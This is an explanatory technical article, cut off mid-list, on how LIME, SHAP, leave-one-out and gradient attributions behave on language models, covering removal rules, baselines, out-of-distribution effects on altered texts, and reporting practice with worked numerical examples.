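# Limits of per-token perturbation attributions such as SHAP and LIME for language and sequence models

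## What do LIME and SHAP compute when the input is text?

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input an attribution score, a signed number for how much that part raised or lowered the output. When the input is text, the parts are words or fragments of words. Two of the most widely used methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME for any classifier, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which builds partly on LIME. Both methods use perturbation, which means they run the model on altered copies of the input and compute the scores from how the output changes.

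People want such scores to reveal problems that a model's accuracy can hide, and LIME did this in an early example. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME's scores showed that the classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

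Neither method needs access to the model's internals. It is enough to query the model many times, as Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) point out in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. This is the main reason the methods spread to language models, whose internals are huge and often inaccessible to the user. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution for large language models, groups word deletion, LIME and SHAP as techniques that require no gradients (the derivatives that rival methods compute from a network's internals). SHAP's tutorial *Text to Text Explanation* covers a summarising model that the user can access only by submitting text and receiving text back. Because the user cannot see the model's probabilities, a text-similarity model is used to stand in for them.

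### A text as a set of switches

Before a language model processes a text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model turns the sequence into numbers, and an attribution method explains one of those numbers. For a sentiment classifier, the obvious choice is the probability of "positive". Many practitioners prefer the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, which is zero when the classes are equally likely. Log-odds have no upper limit, whereas a probability already near 1 can hardly rise when the text gains another word of praise. SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, another tutorial, includes a film review that a small classifier rates 0.924 positive and 0.076 negative, so the log-odds are ln(0.924/0.076), or about 2.50.

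The next step replaces the text with a binary vector that has one entry per token, 1 if the token is present and 0 if it is absent. The original text is the vector of all 1s. Any set of present tokens is called a coalition, a term from cooperative game theory. *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for shapiq, a different attribution library, likewise describes each token as a player in a game.

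The model takes text as input, so a removal rule has to turn each row of switches back into text. The rule may delete the absent tokens or replace them with a mask symbol, a neutral token or a sampled substitute. The SHAP library's text module uses the tokenizer's mask symbol if there is one and an ellipsis otherwise. The choice of replacement can change the result substantially. In the sentiment tutorial, the log-odds for "I like this movie." drop from 5.16 to 0.60 when mask symbols replace "like" and "this", but only to 4.22 when a single ellipsis replaces both words.

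Once the removal rule is set, every coalition S has a score v(S), the model's output when only the tokens in S are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call v the value function and consider it often the most consequential modelling choice in SHAP-style attribution. A text of n tokens has 2ⁿ coalitions, each with its own score. Leave-one-out, LIME and SHAP are different ways of reducing those scores to n numbers, one per token.

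A three-word text is small enough to do this by hand. Take "not bad film", and suppose that a classifier assigns these log-odds of "positive":

| Tokens kept | v |
|---|---|
| none, or "film" | 0 |
| "not", or "not film" | −0.5 |
| "bad", or "bad film" | −2 |
| "not bad", or "not bad film" | +1 |

The numbers are invented but the pattern is ordinary. "Bad" by itself is damning, "not bad" is mild praise, and "film" changes nothing.

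### Leave-one-out

The simplest method, leave-one-out, scores a token as the model's output on the full text minus its output without that token. Scoring n tokens takes n + 1 runs.

Removing "not" leaves "bad film", and the score for "not" is 1 − (−2) = +3. Removing "bad" leaves "not film", and the score for "bad" is 1 − (−0.5) = +1.5. "Film" gets 0. The three scores add up to 4.5, although the whole phrase scores only 1 more than the empty text.

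Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to neural sentiment models. They erased one word at a time and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. For their best model, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, the top-ranked words were "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful". Some words scored negatively, such as "revelatory", which got −0.90 in a review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory performance", because the model was better at recognising the review as negative without it. The negative score means that the word hurt the correct answer, not that it counts against "positive", so anyone comparing scores across papers has to check which output they refer to.

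### LIME

LIME draws on many deletions at once. Mardaoui and Garreau went through the public code as it stood in October 2020 and set out what it does to a text with d distinct words:

1. Pick a number s at random between 1 and d, pick s of the distinct words at random, and delete every copy of each. If "good" occurs ten times, all ten go together.
2. Run the model on what is left and record the output. Do this for 5,000 samples by default.
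3. Give each sample a weight that shrinks as more words go missing.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted samples, with an intercept and one coefficient per word. The coefficients are the scores.

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) repeats this description almost unchanged.

The linear model is a surrogate, meaning a simple model that approximates the real one near a single input. The sample weights determine how near. If t is the fraction of words missing, the weight is exp(−(1 − √(1 − t))² / 2ν²), where ν is a bandwidth that the code sets to 0.25. A sample that has lost half its words gets a weight of about 0.50, and one that has lost nine-tenths gets about 0.02. Since s is equally likely to be anything from 1 to d, the typical sample has lost about half its words, so the approximation is not very local.

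Ribeiro and colleagues also wanted the result to be short, because readers cannot be expected to follow hundreds of weights. Their formulation of LIME minimises the surrogate's weighted squared error while allowing at most K words to have non-zero coefficients. The program first selects K words with the lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refits their coefficients by least squares. The other words get no score.

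Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME, leaving aside its word-selection step, behaves sensibly on simple models. If the model is linear in weighted word frequencies, LIME's coefficient for a word is close to the model's own coefficient times that word's weighted frequency. For small decision trees, the words that decide the outcome get large coefficients. They also proved that the scores converge as the number of samples grows, but their bound on the number of samples needed grows with the ninth power of d, so it becomes very large for a long review. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth ν. In one of their documents, the word "came" has a negative score when ν is about 0.1 and a positive one when it is above 0.2.

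The same thing happens in "not bad film". With the default bandwidth, enough samples to average out random variation, and no cap on the number of words, LIME's scores are about +1.55 for "not", +0.05 for "bad" and −0.61 for "film". If every sample counts equally, the score for "bad" changes to −0.83.

The word "film" has no effect on the model in any context, and its score comes from the sampling. Step 1 always deletes at least one word, so among the samples that keep two words, "film" is present exactly when either "not" or "bad" is missing. The linear fit therefore attributes the effect of separating "not" and "bad" to "film". Three words is a harsh test for a method meant for documents with dozens, but the score results from the method's normal sampling and fitting.

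### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME and five other methods share one form. Each explains the output with a sum, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₘzₘ, where the z's are the switches, M is their number and the φ's are the scores. They then set conditions that the φ's should meet.

The most important condition is completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy and game theorists call efficiency. The scores must add up to the output on the input minus the output on the baseline, the reference against which the method measures everything. Here the baseline is the text with every token switched off. A further condition, consistency, concerns changes to the model: if a token's contribution rises or stays the same in every context, its score must not fall. There is also a housekeeping rule that a feature missing from the original input gets zero. Lundberg and Lee showed that exactly one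 set of scores satisfies all of this. It is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players who earned it jointly:

φᵢ = Σ over S not containing i of ( |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The last bracket is the token's marginal contribution to the coalition S, meaning the change in score when that token joins. The factorials count orderings, so the formula gives the average change in score when token i is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the tokens one by one to an empty text.

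"Bad" can join four coalitions. Adding it to the empty text changes the score by −2 (weight 1/3), and adding it to "film" also changes the score by −2 (weight 1/6). Adding it to "not" changes the score by +1.5 (weight 1/6), as does adding it to "not film" (weight 1/3). The weighted sum is −0.25. Adding "not" changes the score by −0.5 when "bad" is absent and by +3 when it is present. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so "not" gets +1.25. "Film" gets 0. The three values add up to 1, which is the full text's score minus the empty text's score.

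Doing this exactly is hopeless for real texts. Twenty tokens already make more than a million coalitions, and a hundred make about 10³⁰. One way out is sampling: draw some random orders and average the jumps. Lundberg and Lee's own contribution, Kernel SHAP, is a regression like LIME's with a different weight on each coalition:

weight = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) × k × (M − k) )

where k is the number of tokens kept and C(M, k) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and the full text, so the line has to pass through both, and that is what guarantees completeness. Nearly empty and nearly full texts count for far more than half-empty ones. With 15 tokens, a coalition of 1 or 14 has 1,716 times the weight of a coalition of 7 or 8.

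With three tokens, the formula gives all six partial texts the same weight, 1/3, and the regression returns the Shapley values +1.25, −0.25 and 0. LIME can run the model on the same shortened texts and give different scores. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and that the resulting scores can violate completeness or consistency. In this example, LIME's fitted line, including its intercept, predicts about −0.17 for the full phrase, but the model outputs +1.

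The uniqueness theorem, though, guarantees only a consistent division of v among the tokens, whatever v is. In the 2017 paper, v(S) is the model's average output over the values the missing features might have taken. According to its documentation, the SHAP text module returns a single altered text per coalition, with no averaging. Sarpong and Commey call this a single-reference value function, and it can give different Shapley values from those the paper defines.

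### What the SHAP library runs on text

In the sentiment tutorial, the SHAP library explains a text classifier with its partition explainer rather than with random orders or Kernel SHAP. The partition explainer first arranges the tokens in a tree of nested groups. It divides the credit among the largest groups, then divides each group's share among its subgroups, and so on down the tree. Game theorists call the results Owen values. They average only over orders in which the members of a group arrive together, so they can differ from plain Shapley values. The two are equal for linear models and for "not bad film". According to the SHAP documentation, the running time with a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially.

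The film review has log-odds of 2.50, compared with −0.25 for the baseline, in which the tokens are masked. The scores add up to the difference of 2.75. Many of them apply to runs of tokens. For example, "it is to good" (the reviewer's spelling) gets +1.45 as a block of four, and "characters cannot be overcome with" gets −0.66 as a block of five. The better reason to use log-odds is that they have no upper limit. The tutorial recommends them because they make the scores add up correctly, but the scores in its first run, which used raw probabilities, also add up to the full difference between 0.437 and 0.924.

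The partition explainer is one of many methods derived from SHAP. Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods*, reviewed 41 of them for use in language processing. L-Shapley and C-Shapley save time by using only some of the coalitions, chosen by which words are neighbours. HEDGE starts with the whole text, repeatedly splits it where the parts interact least, and scores the pieces at every level. GrammarSHAP groups words by the sentence's grammar, and TimeSHAP adapts Kernel SHAP to sequences of events. Some methods, such as DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, need access to the network's internals, so they lose the advantage that made perturbation popular. For scoring the parts of a text, Mosca and colleagues preferred HEDGE, especially for long texts, because they thought scoring single words oversimplifies language.

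### Three scores for "bad"

| Method | "not" | "bad" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +3 | +1.5 | 0 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | +1.55 | +0.05 | −0.61 |
| Shapley value | +1.25 | −0.25 | 0 |

The methods even give opposite signs for "bad", although the arithmetic in the table is correct, because each row measures something different about the same eight outputs.

The leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing "bad" from this phrase, which would lower the log-odds by 1.5. Shapley values divide the total of +1 among the words by averaging each word's contribution over all the orders in which the words can be added. The value for "bad" is negative because in half of those orders it is added before "not" and lowers the log-odds by 2. LIME's coefficient comes from the linear function that best approximates the model on versions of the phrase with words randomly removed,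 and it changes with the definition of "nearby".

The disagreement arises because the effect of "bad" in this model depends on whether "not" is present. "Bad" changes the output by −2 without "not" and by +1.5 with it. No single number can represent both effects, and the Shapley value of −0.25 is their average. Deleting "bad" from the phrase lowers the output from +1 to −0.5, but a reader who sees −0.25 next to the word will probably conclude that deleting it would raise the score a little.

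## Is there such a thing as a small change to a word?

LIME is meant to explain how a model behaves near one input, which assumes that the input has near neighbours. Numeric inputs do. For example, a bank can raise an applicant's income in a credit model from $50,000 to $50,001 and see how the output responds. LIME can draw new values for numeric inputs from a normal distribution, and its documentation lists an option to centre the draws on the input being explained.

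A token cannot be changed slightly. A model's vocabulary is a numbered list, often tens of thousands of entries long, and the numbering is arbitrary, so token 2,205 need not be similar to token 2,204. The smallest possible edit is to remove a token or swap it for another, and that can reverse the meaning of the text. For example, removing "not" from "not bad film" moves the invented classifier's log-odds from +1 to −2.

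A small change to a word could mean replacing it with a similar word, but similarity in meaning is hard to measure. Language models represent each token as an embedding, a vector of numbers. Harbecke (2021), in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, explains that learned embeddings place words close together when they occur in similar contexts. Opposites can therefore be close together too, since almost anything that can be warm can be cold. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, discuss limiting replacements to words within a maximum distance of the original. They call the choice of distance subjective and add that it is unclear which layers of a language model capture meaning well enough to measure it.

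### How local is LIME?

LIME for text avoids measuring word similarity by counting missing words instead. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that a sample's weight depends only on how many distinct words were removed. LIME therefore treats a copy of a review without "the" as exactly as close to the original as a copy without "not".

The neighbourhood is also wide, because the average sample is missing about half its words and the weights only partly make up for that. LIME's documentation gives cosine distance and a kernel width of 25 as the defaults. This width is equivalent to a bandwidth of 0.25, because the code multiplies the distance by 100. In a long text, this weighting lowers the average share of missing words only to about 30%. Samples missing more than half their words carry about 18% of the total weight, nearly as much as the 20% carried by samples missing a tenth or less.

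LIME also generates few close copies of the original text. For a review with 50 distinct words, only about 100 of the default 5,000 samples are missing exactly one word, which is about two samples for each word.

A user can narrow LIME's neighbourhood, but LIME then needs more samples to produce stable scores. Mardaoui and Garreau's bound on the number of samples contains the factor exp(10/ν²), which is about 10⁶⁹ at the default bandwidth and 10²⁷⁸ at half of it. The bound is far too loose for choosing a sample size, but a narrower kernel does require more samples because it gives most of them almost no weight. The narrowest useful neighbourhood consists of the text itself and the copies that each lack one word. A linear fit to those returns the leave-one-out scores exactly, so even the most local version of LIME measures the effect of removing a whole word.

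According to the documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Sarpong and Commey treat locality as a modelling assumption about which altered inputs should represent nearby alternatives. Researchers have modified LIME so often that *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) reviews only its variants, and it lists stability among the gaps in earlier work.

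Even programs that share the name LIME can use different neighbourhoods. By default, the original library deletes every copy of a word, but it also has a setting that scores each position separately and replaces the word there with the string "UNKWORDZ". The documentation reserves this setting for classifiers that use word order, as practically every modern language model does. Because "UNKWORDZ" is not an ordinary word, a subword tokenizer will split it into fragments, so removing one word can add several tokens.

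Other libraries set their own defaults. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_text* uses the position-by-position setting by default, and the LIME code in ferret uses a mask symbol. Interpreto defaults to 100 altered copies and a perturbation probability of 0.5. If that probability applies to each word independently, a copy of a 50-word text will almost never keep more than three-quarters of its words, so the 100 copies will probably include none that are close to the original.

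### Seven ways to remove a word

Each removal rule compares the original text with a different alternative. The table shows what happens to "fairly" in "The film is fairly good."

| Removal rule | What the model receives | Counterfactual question |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The sentence without "fairly", closed up | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Mask symbol | The token that hides words during training | What if some word stood here, but the model could not see which? |
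| Unknown token | The token for words outside the vocabulary | What if the writer had used a word the model does not know? |
| Zero vector | An embedding of all zeros | What if this position held a vector that belongs to no chosen word? |
| Attention mask | "Fairly", hidden from the other positions | What if the rest of the sentence could not draw on this word? |
| Nearest token | "Quite", for instance | What if the writer had chosen a close synonym? |
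| Sampled substitute | "Very", "not" and others, as often as a language model expects them | What if the writer had used a typical word for this place? |

The attention mask works on transformers, the standard design for language models, in which a mechanism called attention passes information between positions.

These differences can change the sign of a score. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sentiment classifier gives "The film is fairly good." log-odds of +2 for "positive". Deleting "fairly" leaves "The film is good.", which gets +3, so the leave-one-out score for "fairly" is 2 − 3 = −1. If we replace "fairly" with "quite" and the output stays at +2, the score is 0. If a language model instead fills the gap with "very" half the time (+4) and "not" the other half (−3), the average output is +0.5 and the score is 2 − 0.5 = +1.5.

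All of these sentences are good English, and the classifier is the same throughout. "Fairly good" is weaker praise than "good", but it is better than the average of "very good" and "not good".

Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, compared removal rules on real classifiers. Their own method, OLM, subtracts the average output over substitutes from the output on the original:

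score = f(x) − Σ p(w | rest of the text) × f(x with w in the gap)

Here w runs over the possible substitutes, and p is the probability that a language model gives each one. One test sentence was "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending", which the classifier correctly labelled negative. The largest score for any token was 1 with deletion but 0.35 with replacement by the unknown token. Only the methods that used sampled substitutes gave "forced" a high score.

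The probability of "negative" stayed at about 1 when "cold", "low" or "old" replaced "forced", but fell below 0.001 when "warm", "nice" or "wonderful" did. Over the 43 of 100 draws that Harbecke and Alt list, the average is about 0.55. A rule that picked a single substitute could therefore score "forced" at about 0 or about 1, depending on whether it picked "cold" or "warm".

Across whole datasets, the correlation between OLM's scores and deletion scores averaged 0.60 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 for sentiment and 0.25 for judging grammaticality. The low correlation for grammaticality is unsurprising because deleting a word often breaks a sentence, whereas a language model usually replaces it with one that fits.

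Harbecke and Alt prefer substitutes because deletion and unknown tokens often leave text that nobody would write. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object to zero vectors for a similar reason and also average over possible tokens. How much such unnatural text distorts a model's output is an empirical question. Sampled substitutes have a different weakness, which follows from the formula: the score depends on how predictable a word is as well as on its effect. If the language model gives the original word a probability of one, every substitute is that same word, and the score is zero however heavily the classifier relies on it.

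Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that a language model can also propose words that are grammatical but make no sense for the task. They expect that the model's errors could grow if SHAP used it to fill many gaps at once.

### The space between words

Gradient methods appear to avoid the problem, because a program can change the numbers in an embedding by any amount. The best known of them, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline to the embeddings of the actual text. The baseline is often the embedding of the padding token, which fills up short texts. Along the line, the method adds up how strongly the output responds to each coordinate:

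IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method has completeness.

Only the two ends of the line correspond to token sequences. A point 40% of the way from padding to "good" is generally not the embedding of any word, and the model did not encounter it in training. Harbecke and Alt contrast this with images, where a slightly altered picture is still a picture, and conclude that explanations of language models should not rely on gradients.

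Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Look among the nearest neighbours of the current word for an "anchor" word.
2. Adjust the anchor's coordinates so that each lies between the original word and the baseline. The result is the next point on the path.
3. Repeat from the anchor until the path has enough points.

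Their approximation of the integral requires this adjustment, but it moves the points off the words again. For one sentiment classifier, based on the small language model DistilBERT, the average distance from a path point to the nearest word fell by a third, from 0.344 to 0.229, so the path still runs mostly between words. Sanyal and Ren nevertheless report better results than earlier gradient methods in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

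Enguehard (2023) repeated the comparison in *Sequential Integrated Gradients* with the mask symbol as the baseline instead of padding, and the ranking reversed. One measure was how much the predicted class's probability dropped when the 20% of words with the highest scores were removed. On that measure, the straight line beat the discretised path in all nine combinations. With DistilBERT on short film-review sentences, for example, the drop was 0.445 for the straight line and 0.384 for the discretised path.

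Enguehard argues that padding is a poor baseline because its embedding is untrained and could lie near a meaningful word, while training has taught the model to treat the mask symbol as a stand-in for any word. The result also weakens the case that Integrated Gradients performs poorly because its path strays far from real words. In these tests, the choice of baseline seems to have mattered more than the path. However, *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) proposes another path close to real words and reports gains on almost all its measures for sentiment and question answering.

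Enguehard mainly objects that the straight line changes every word at once, so the intermediate points can together represent a sentence with a different meaning. Enguehard proposes moving one word at a time from the mask symbol to its real embedding while holding the others fixed. This method did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients on the same measure in seven of the nine combinations.

But Enguehard also shows that the scores of a word's embedding coordinates add up to the model's output on the full text minus its output with that word masked. This is the leave-one-out score with a mask symbol. Apart from numerical error and a scaling factor common to the whole text, the word's score therefore doesn't depend on the path through embedding space, and anyone could compute it without gradients by running the model one extra time per word.

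### What researchers need to report

SHAP scores also depend on the endpoint, because completeness fixes their sum only relative to a baseline. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, but it also happens with words. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a text names New York and 0 otherwise. With a blank baseline, "New" and "York" each get a Shapley value of ½. With "New Delhi" as the baseline, "York" gets 1 and "New" gets 0, because only the second word differs. Sarpong and Commey consider this a fault only if researchers don't state the baseline or present their scores as the only correct ones.

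Their taxonomy of July 2026 sorts attribution methods by five choices: the value function, the reference or baseline, the path between baseline and input, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule by which some methods pass credit backwards through a network. From these they derive a ten-item reporting checklist. Their two worked examples are a credit model and an image classifier. For LIME on a film review, the entries might look like this:

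| Item | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Named sentiment classifier; probability of "positive" |
| Features and display | Distinct words, all copies together; ten largest signed scores |
| Baseline | Text with every word deleted |
| Value function and perturbations | Deletion; number of missing words uniform; kernel width 25 on cosine distance |
| Sampling design | Random sets of words of the chosen size |
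| Guarantees | No completeness |
| Approximation | 5,000 samples; random seed; spread over repeated runs |
| Sanity check | Change in scores after randomising the model's weights |
| Evaluation | One measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| Known weaknesses | Unnatural texts; dependence on kernel width |

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share a value function, baseline, path and perturbation distribution. By that standard, the scores of −1 and +1.5 for "fairly" do not conflict.

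The checklist doesn't determine whether to delete a word or substitute another, so someone still has to choose. An editor deciding whether to cut "fairly" needs the deletion score, because it measures the effect of making that cut. A researcher comparing how the classifier treats "fairly" and other words that could take its place needs substitutes.

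## How do models respond to texts with words missing?

Deleting "fairly" from "The film is fairly good." leaves a natural sentence, but most of the texts that LIME and SHAP give the model are less natural. A typical LIME sample is missing about half its tokens. Shapley values weight every coalition size equally, so about half the weight falls on texts that have lost at least half their tokens.

Texts with words missing are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data. Models tend to be less reliable on them, so a word's score may reflect the model's reaction to broken text instead of the word's contribution to normal text. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a sentiment classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun." a 0.979 probability of being positive. When a padding token replaces the comma before "great", the probability drops to 0.890. The comma therefore scores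 0.089, although it expresses no sentiment.

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) imagine a more extreme case in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*. Their classifier judges every natural text correctly but gives the opposite answer when a text has no verb. Deleting "was" from "The food was nice." flips the answer, so "was" looks like strong evidence that the review is positive, even though people who submit ordinary sentences would never encounter this behaviour.

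### How far does deletion move a text?

Rychener and colleagues measured the shift with BERT, an early transformer that many text classifiers build on. They took 10,000 Wikipedia snippets and made two altered versions of each, one with a random sentence removed and one with the same number of words removed at random. They then used BERT to compute embeddings for all three sets of texts.

The Wasserstein distance between two clouds is the average distance that the points of one must travel to form the other, when the points are matched to make that average as small as possible. The distance from the original texts was 8.6 after removing scattered words and 4.1 after removing a sentence. Both versions had lost the same number of words, so the difference comes from where the words were removed.

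In a second test, they trained a program to tell the embeddings of intact texts from those of altered ones, using four language models and text from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Amazon reviews and Reddit. When a sentence was missing, the program did little better than guessing, except with RoBERTa, a retrained variant of BERT. It did much better when five words were missing. The Wikipedia passages average about 138 words, so removing fewer than 4% of the words leaves a detectable trace in the embedding, though that trace does not necessarily change a classifier's answer.

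### How much of the damage is due to unfamiliarity?

Accuracy on altered texts is a more direct measure. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) tested BERT classifiers on three tasks in *Double Trouble*. Deleting one token, as leave-one-out does, lowered accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on film reviews, 4.9 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 1.1 on reading-comprehension passages of about 300 tokens. LIME's samples lowered it by 16.4, 25.7 and 17.9 points on the same tasks.

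Removing words lowers a model's accuracy for two reasons. A review without "dreadful" is an odd text, and it also contains less evidence. One way to separate the two effects is to train another model on texts with the same kind of words missing. Such texts are not unusual for that model, so any remaining drop in accuracy should come mostly from the missing information.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) found that removing all nouns from the test texts lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on MNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, from 87.8% to 72.8%. A version trained without nouns reached 77.7% on the same texts. This suggests that unfamiliarity with noun-free text accounts for 4.9 of the 15 lost points, or about a third, and for 3.1 of the 13.7 points BERT lost. The split is rough because the retrained model may also have learned to use different words.

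### Scores that depend on the random seed

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* that scores from unfamiliar inputs mislead readers. In their example, a classifier learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an attribution method removes a word by replacing it with the mask symbol.

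Each text has only one token, so masking it always leaves the same input, the mask symbol alone. A word's score is therefore f(word) − f(mask). The mask symbol never appeared in the sentiment data, so the classifier did not learn from that data what to output for it. That output depends largely on the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and on the model's prior, meaning its tendencies before training on the task.

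In an invented example, two training runs produce classifiers that agree on every real word. Both give "good" a 0.95 probability of being positive, "film" 0.50 and "dreadful" 0.05. But the first outputs 0.30 for the mask symbol and the second outputs 0.80. If a word's score is its probability minus the mask's, "film" scores +0.20 in the first classifier and −0.30 in the second, and the score for "good" falls from +0.65 to +0.15.

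Hase and colleagues call such explanations socially misaligned because they convey something other than what people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, but here it partly reflects chance in training. The example is extreme, since a 20-token review with one token masked still has 19 familiar tokens that help determine the output. Networks trained with different seeds also give different outputs on ordinary inputs, though to a lesser degree.

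One reply is that a trained model's response to a deletion is still a fact about that model. Hase and colleagues accept this and reject an older objection, that nobody can tell whether the output changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. They argue that, for a single trained model, replacing the tokens clearly caused the change in output. The altered text would have been familiar only if the training data had been different, and then the model would have been different too.

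The disagreement is therefore about the purpose of the score. A company whose scanner drops words needs to know how its classifier handles gaps, so the odd behaviour of the verbless-sentence classifier would matter to it. The value of f(mask) doesn't help someone who wants to know what the classifier learned about "film".

### Which removal rule disturbs a model least?

Hase and colleagues also compared five removal rules on film reviews and sentence pairs. For each dataset, they trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random. They treated higher accuracy as a sign that the altered texts were more familiar to the model.

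| Removal rule | Accuracy on altered texts |
|---|---|
| Attention mask | One of the two best rules |
| Mask symbol | One of the two best rules |
| Deletion | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask (RoBERTa, film reviews) |
| Zero vector | Up to 10.5 points below the mask symbol (BERT, film reviews) |
| Sampled substitutes | Often more than 10 points below the best rule |

The mask symbol's good result raises doubts about Kim and colleagues' decision to leave it out of their own comparison. They left it out because classifiers never encounter it in training, but BERT and RoBERTa did encounter it in their earlier training as language models, which may be why it worked well.

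The poor result for substitutes is harder to interpret. For the other four rules, Hase and colleagues made ten altered copies of each text and took the majority answer. Substitutes required too much computation for that, so they made only one copy of each text. Even when each copy keeps only a fifth of the tokens, ten copies together contain about 89% of the original tokens. Some of the gap must come from this difference in procedure, but the experiment cannot show how much.

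The way a word is removed still matters in newer systems. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) studies a system that predicts sentiment from words, sound and video. It compares deleting the most influential word in each utterance from the text with masking that word after BERT has encoded the sentence. The two effects on class probability agreed only weakly. After encoding, the other words' vectors carry traces of the masked word.

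### Training the model on damaged text

Hase and colleagues propose counterfactual training, which adds texts with missing words to the model's training data so that such inputs are no longer unusual for the model. For every training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens, chosen at random.

It raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between the removal rules tested with it, which did not include substitutes. Accuracy on intact texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. The largest drop was on a set of medical-evidence questions, from 58.8% to 57.4%, and there was no drop on a fact-checking dataset.

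*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) extends the idea to 16 datasets. They leave half of each training batch intact and mask anywhere from 0% to 100% of the tokens in the other half. To test whether masked texts are familiar to the network, they record the typical range of its internal values on masked validation texts and check whether the values for a new masked text fall outside that range. They acknowledge that this test can detect unfamiliar inputs but cannot prove that an input is familiar.

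Retraining the model on texts with words missing is the most direct repair, but it isn't an option for people who can't train the model, such as those explaining a hosted one. The retrained model's scores also don't explain the original model, because a model trained to predict labels from a twentieth of a text may rely on different words from a model trained only on full texts.

### Filling the gaps with likely words

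Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalisation, keeps the classifier unchanged and replaces the missing word with substitutes, each weighted by the likelihood BERT assigns it. In the comma example, replacing the comma with "not" would lower the probability of "positive" to 0.457. BERT assigns "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 in that position, so this substitution adds about 0.001 to the comma's score.

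Over 500 explanations, words that human annotators had tagged as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method and 0.175 with padding. As intended, punctuation and filler words no longer look important.

Important words can also receive scores near zero. Pham and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to recognise the contradiction between a sentence in which people "prepare hot air balloons for takeoff" and one in which they "prepare cars for racing". BERT predicts "hot" from its neighbours with a probability of 0.9997, so the word's score cannot exceed 0.0003 on the probability scale. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times.

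Across the three tasks, BERT's top prediction was the removed word 49% to 65% of the time. In those cases, the substitute restores the information the method was supposed to remove.

Kim and colleagues' main evidence for input marginalisation came from a test that replaces the highest-scoring words with BERT's suggestions and measures how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Pham and colleagues found that the method came first in this test but last when they deleted the words instead. Plain leave-one-out came first in the deletion version, so each method did best when the test removed words the way that method does.

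Pham and colleagues therefore removed the top-scoring words from the whole dataset and retrained the classifier. A good ranking should leave the new classifier with little to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking. With 10% of the words removed, accuracy was 74.6% under leave-one-out's ranking and 76.2% under input marginalisation's, so leave-one-out was slightly better. With 20% or 30% removed, the differences were not statistically significant.

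This makes sense if deleting a single word does little damage. LIME deletes many words at once, so repairing the text can help it more. When Pham and colleagues used BERT to fill the gaps in LIME's samples, LIME's scores improved slightly but consistently in the retraining test, though they agreed slightly less with human highlights.

### LIME-LLM

Newer language models can rewrite a text with many gaps far more fluently than BERT. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, use one to produce LIME's samples:

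1. Choose which words to keep and which to replace.
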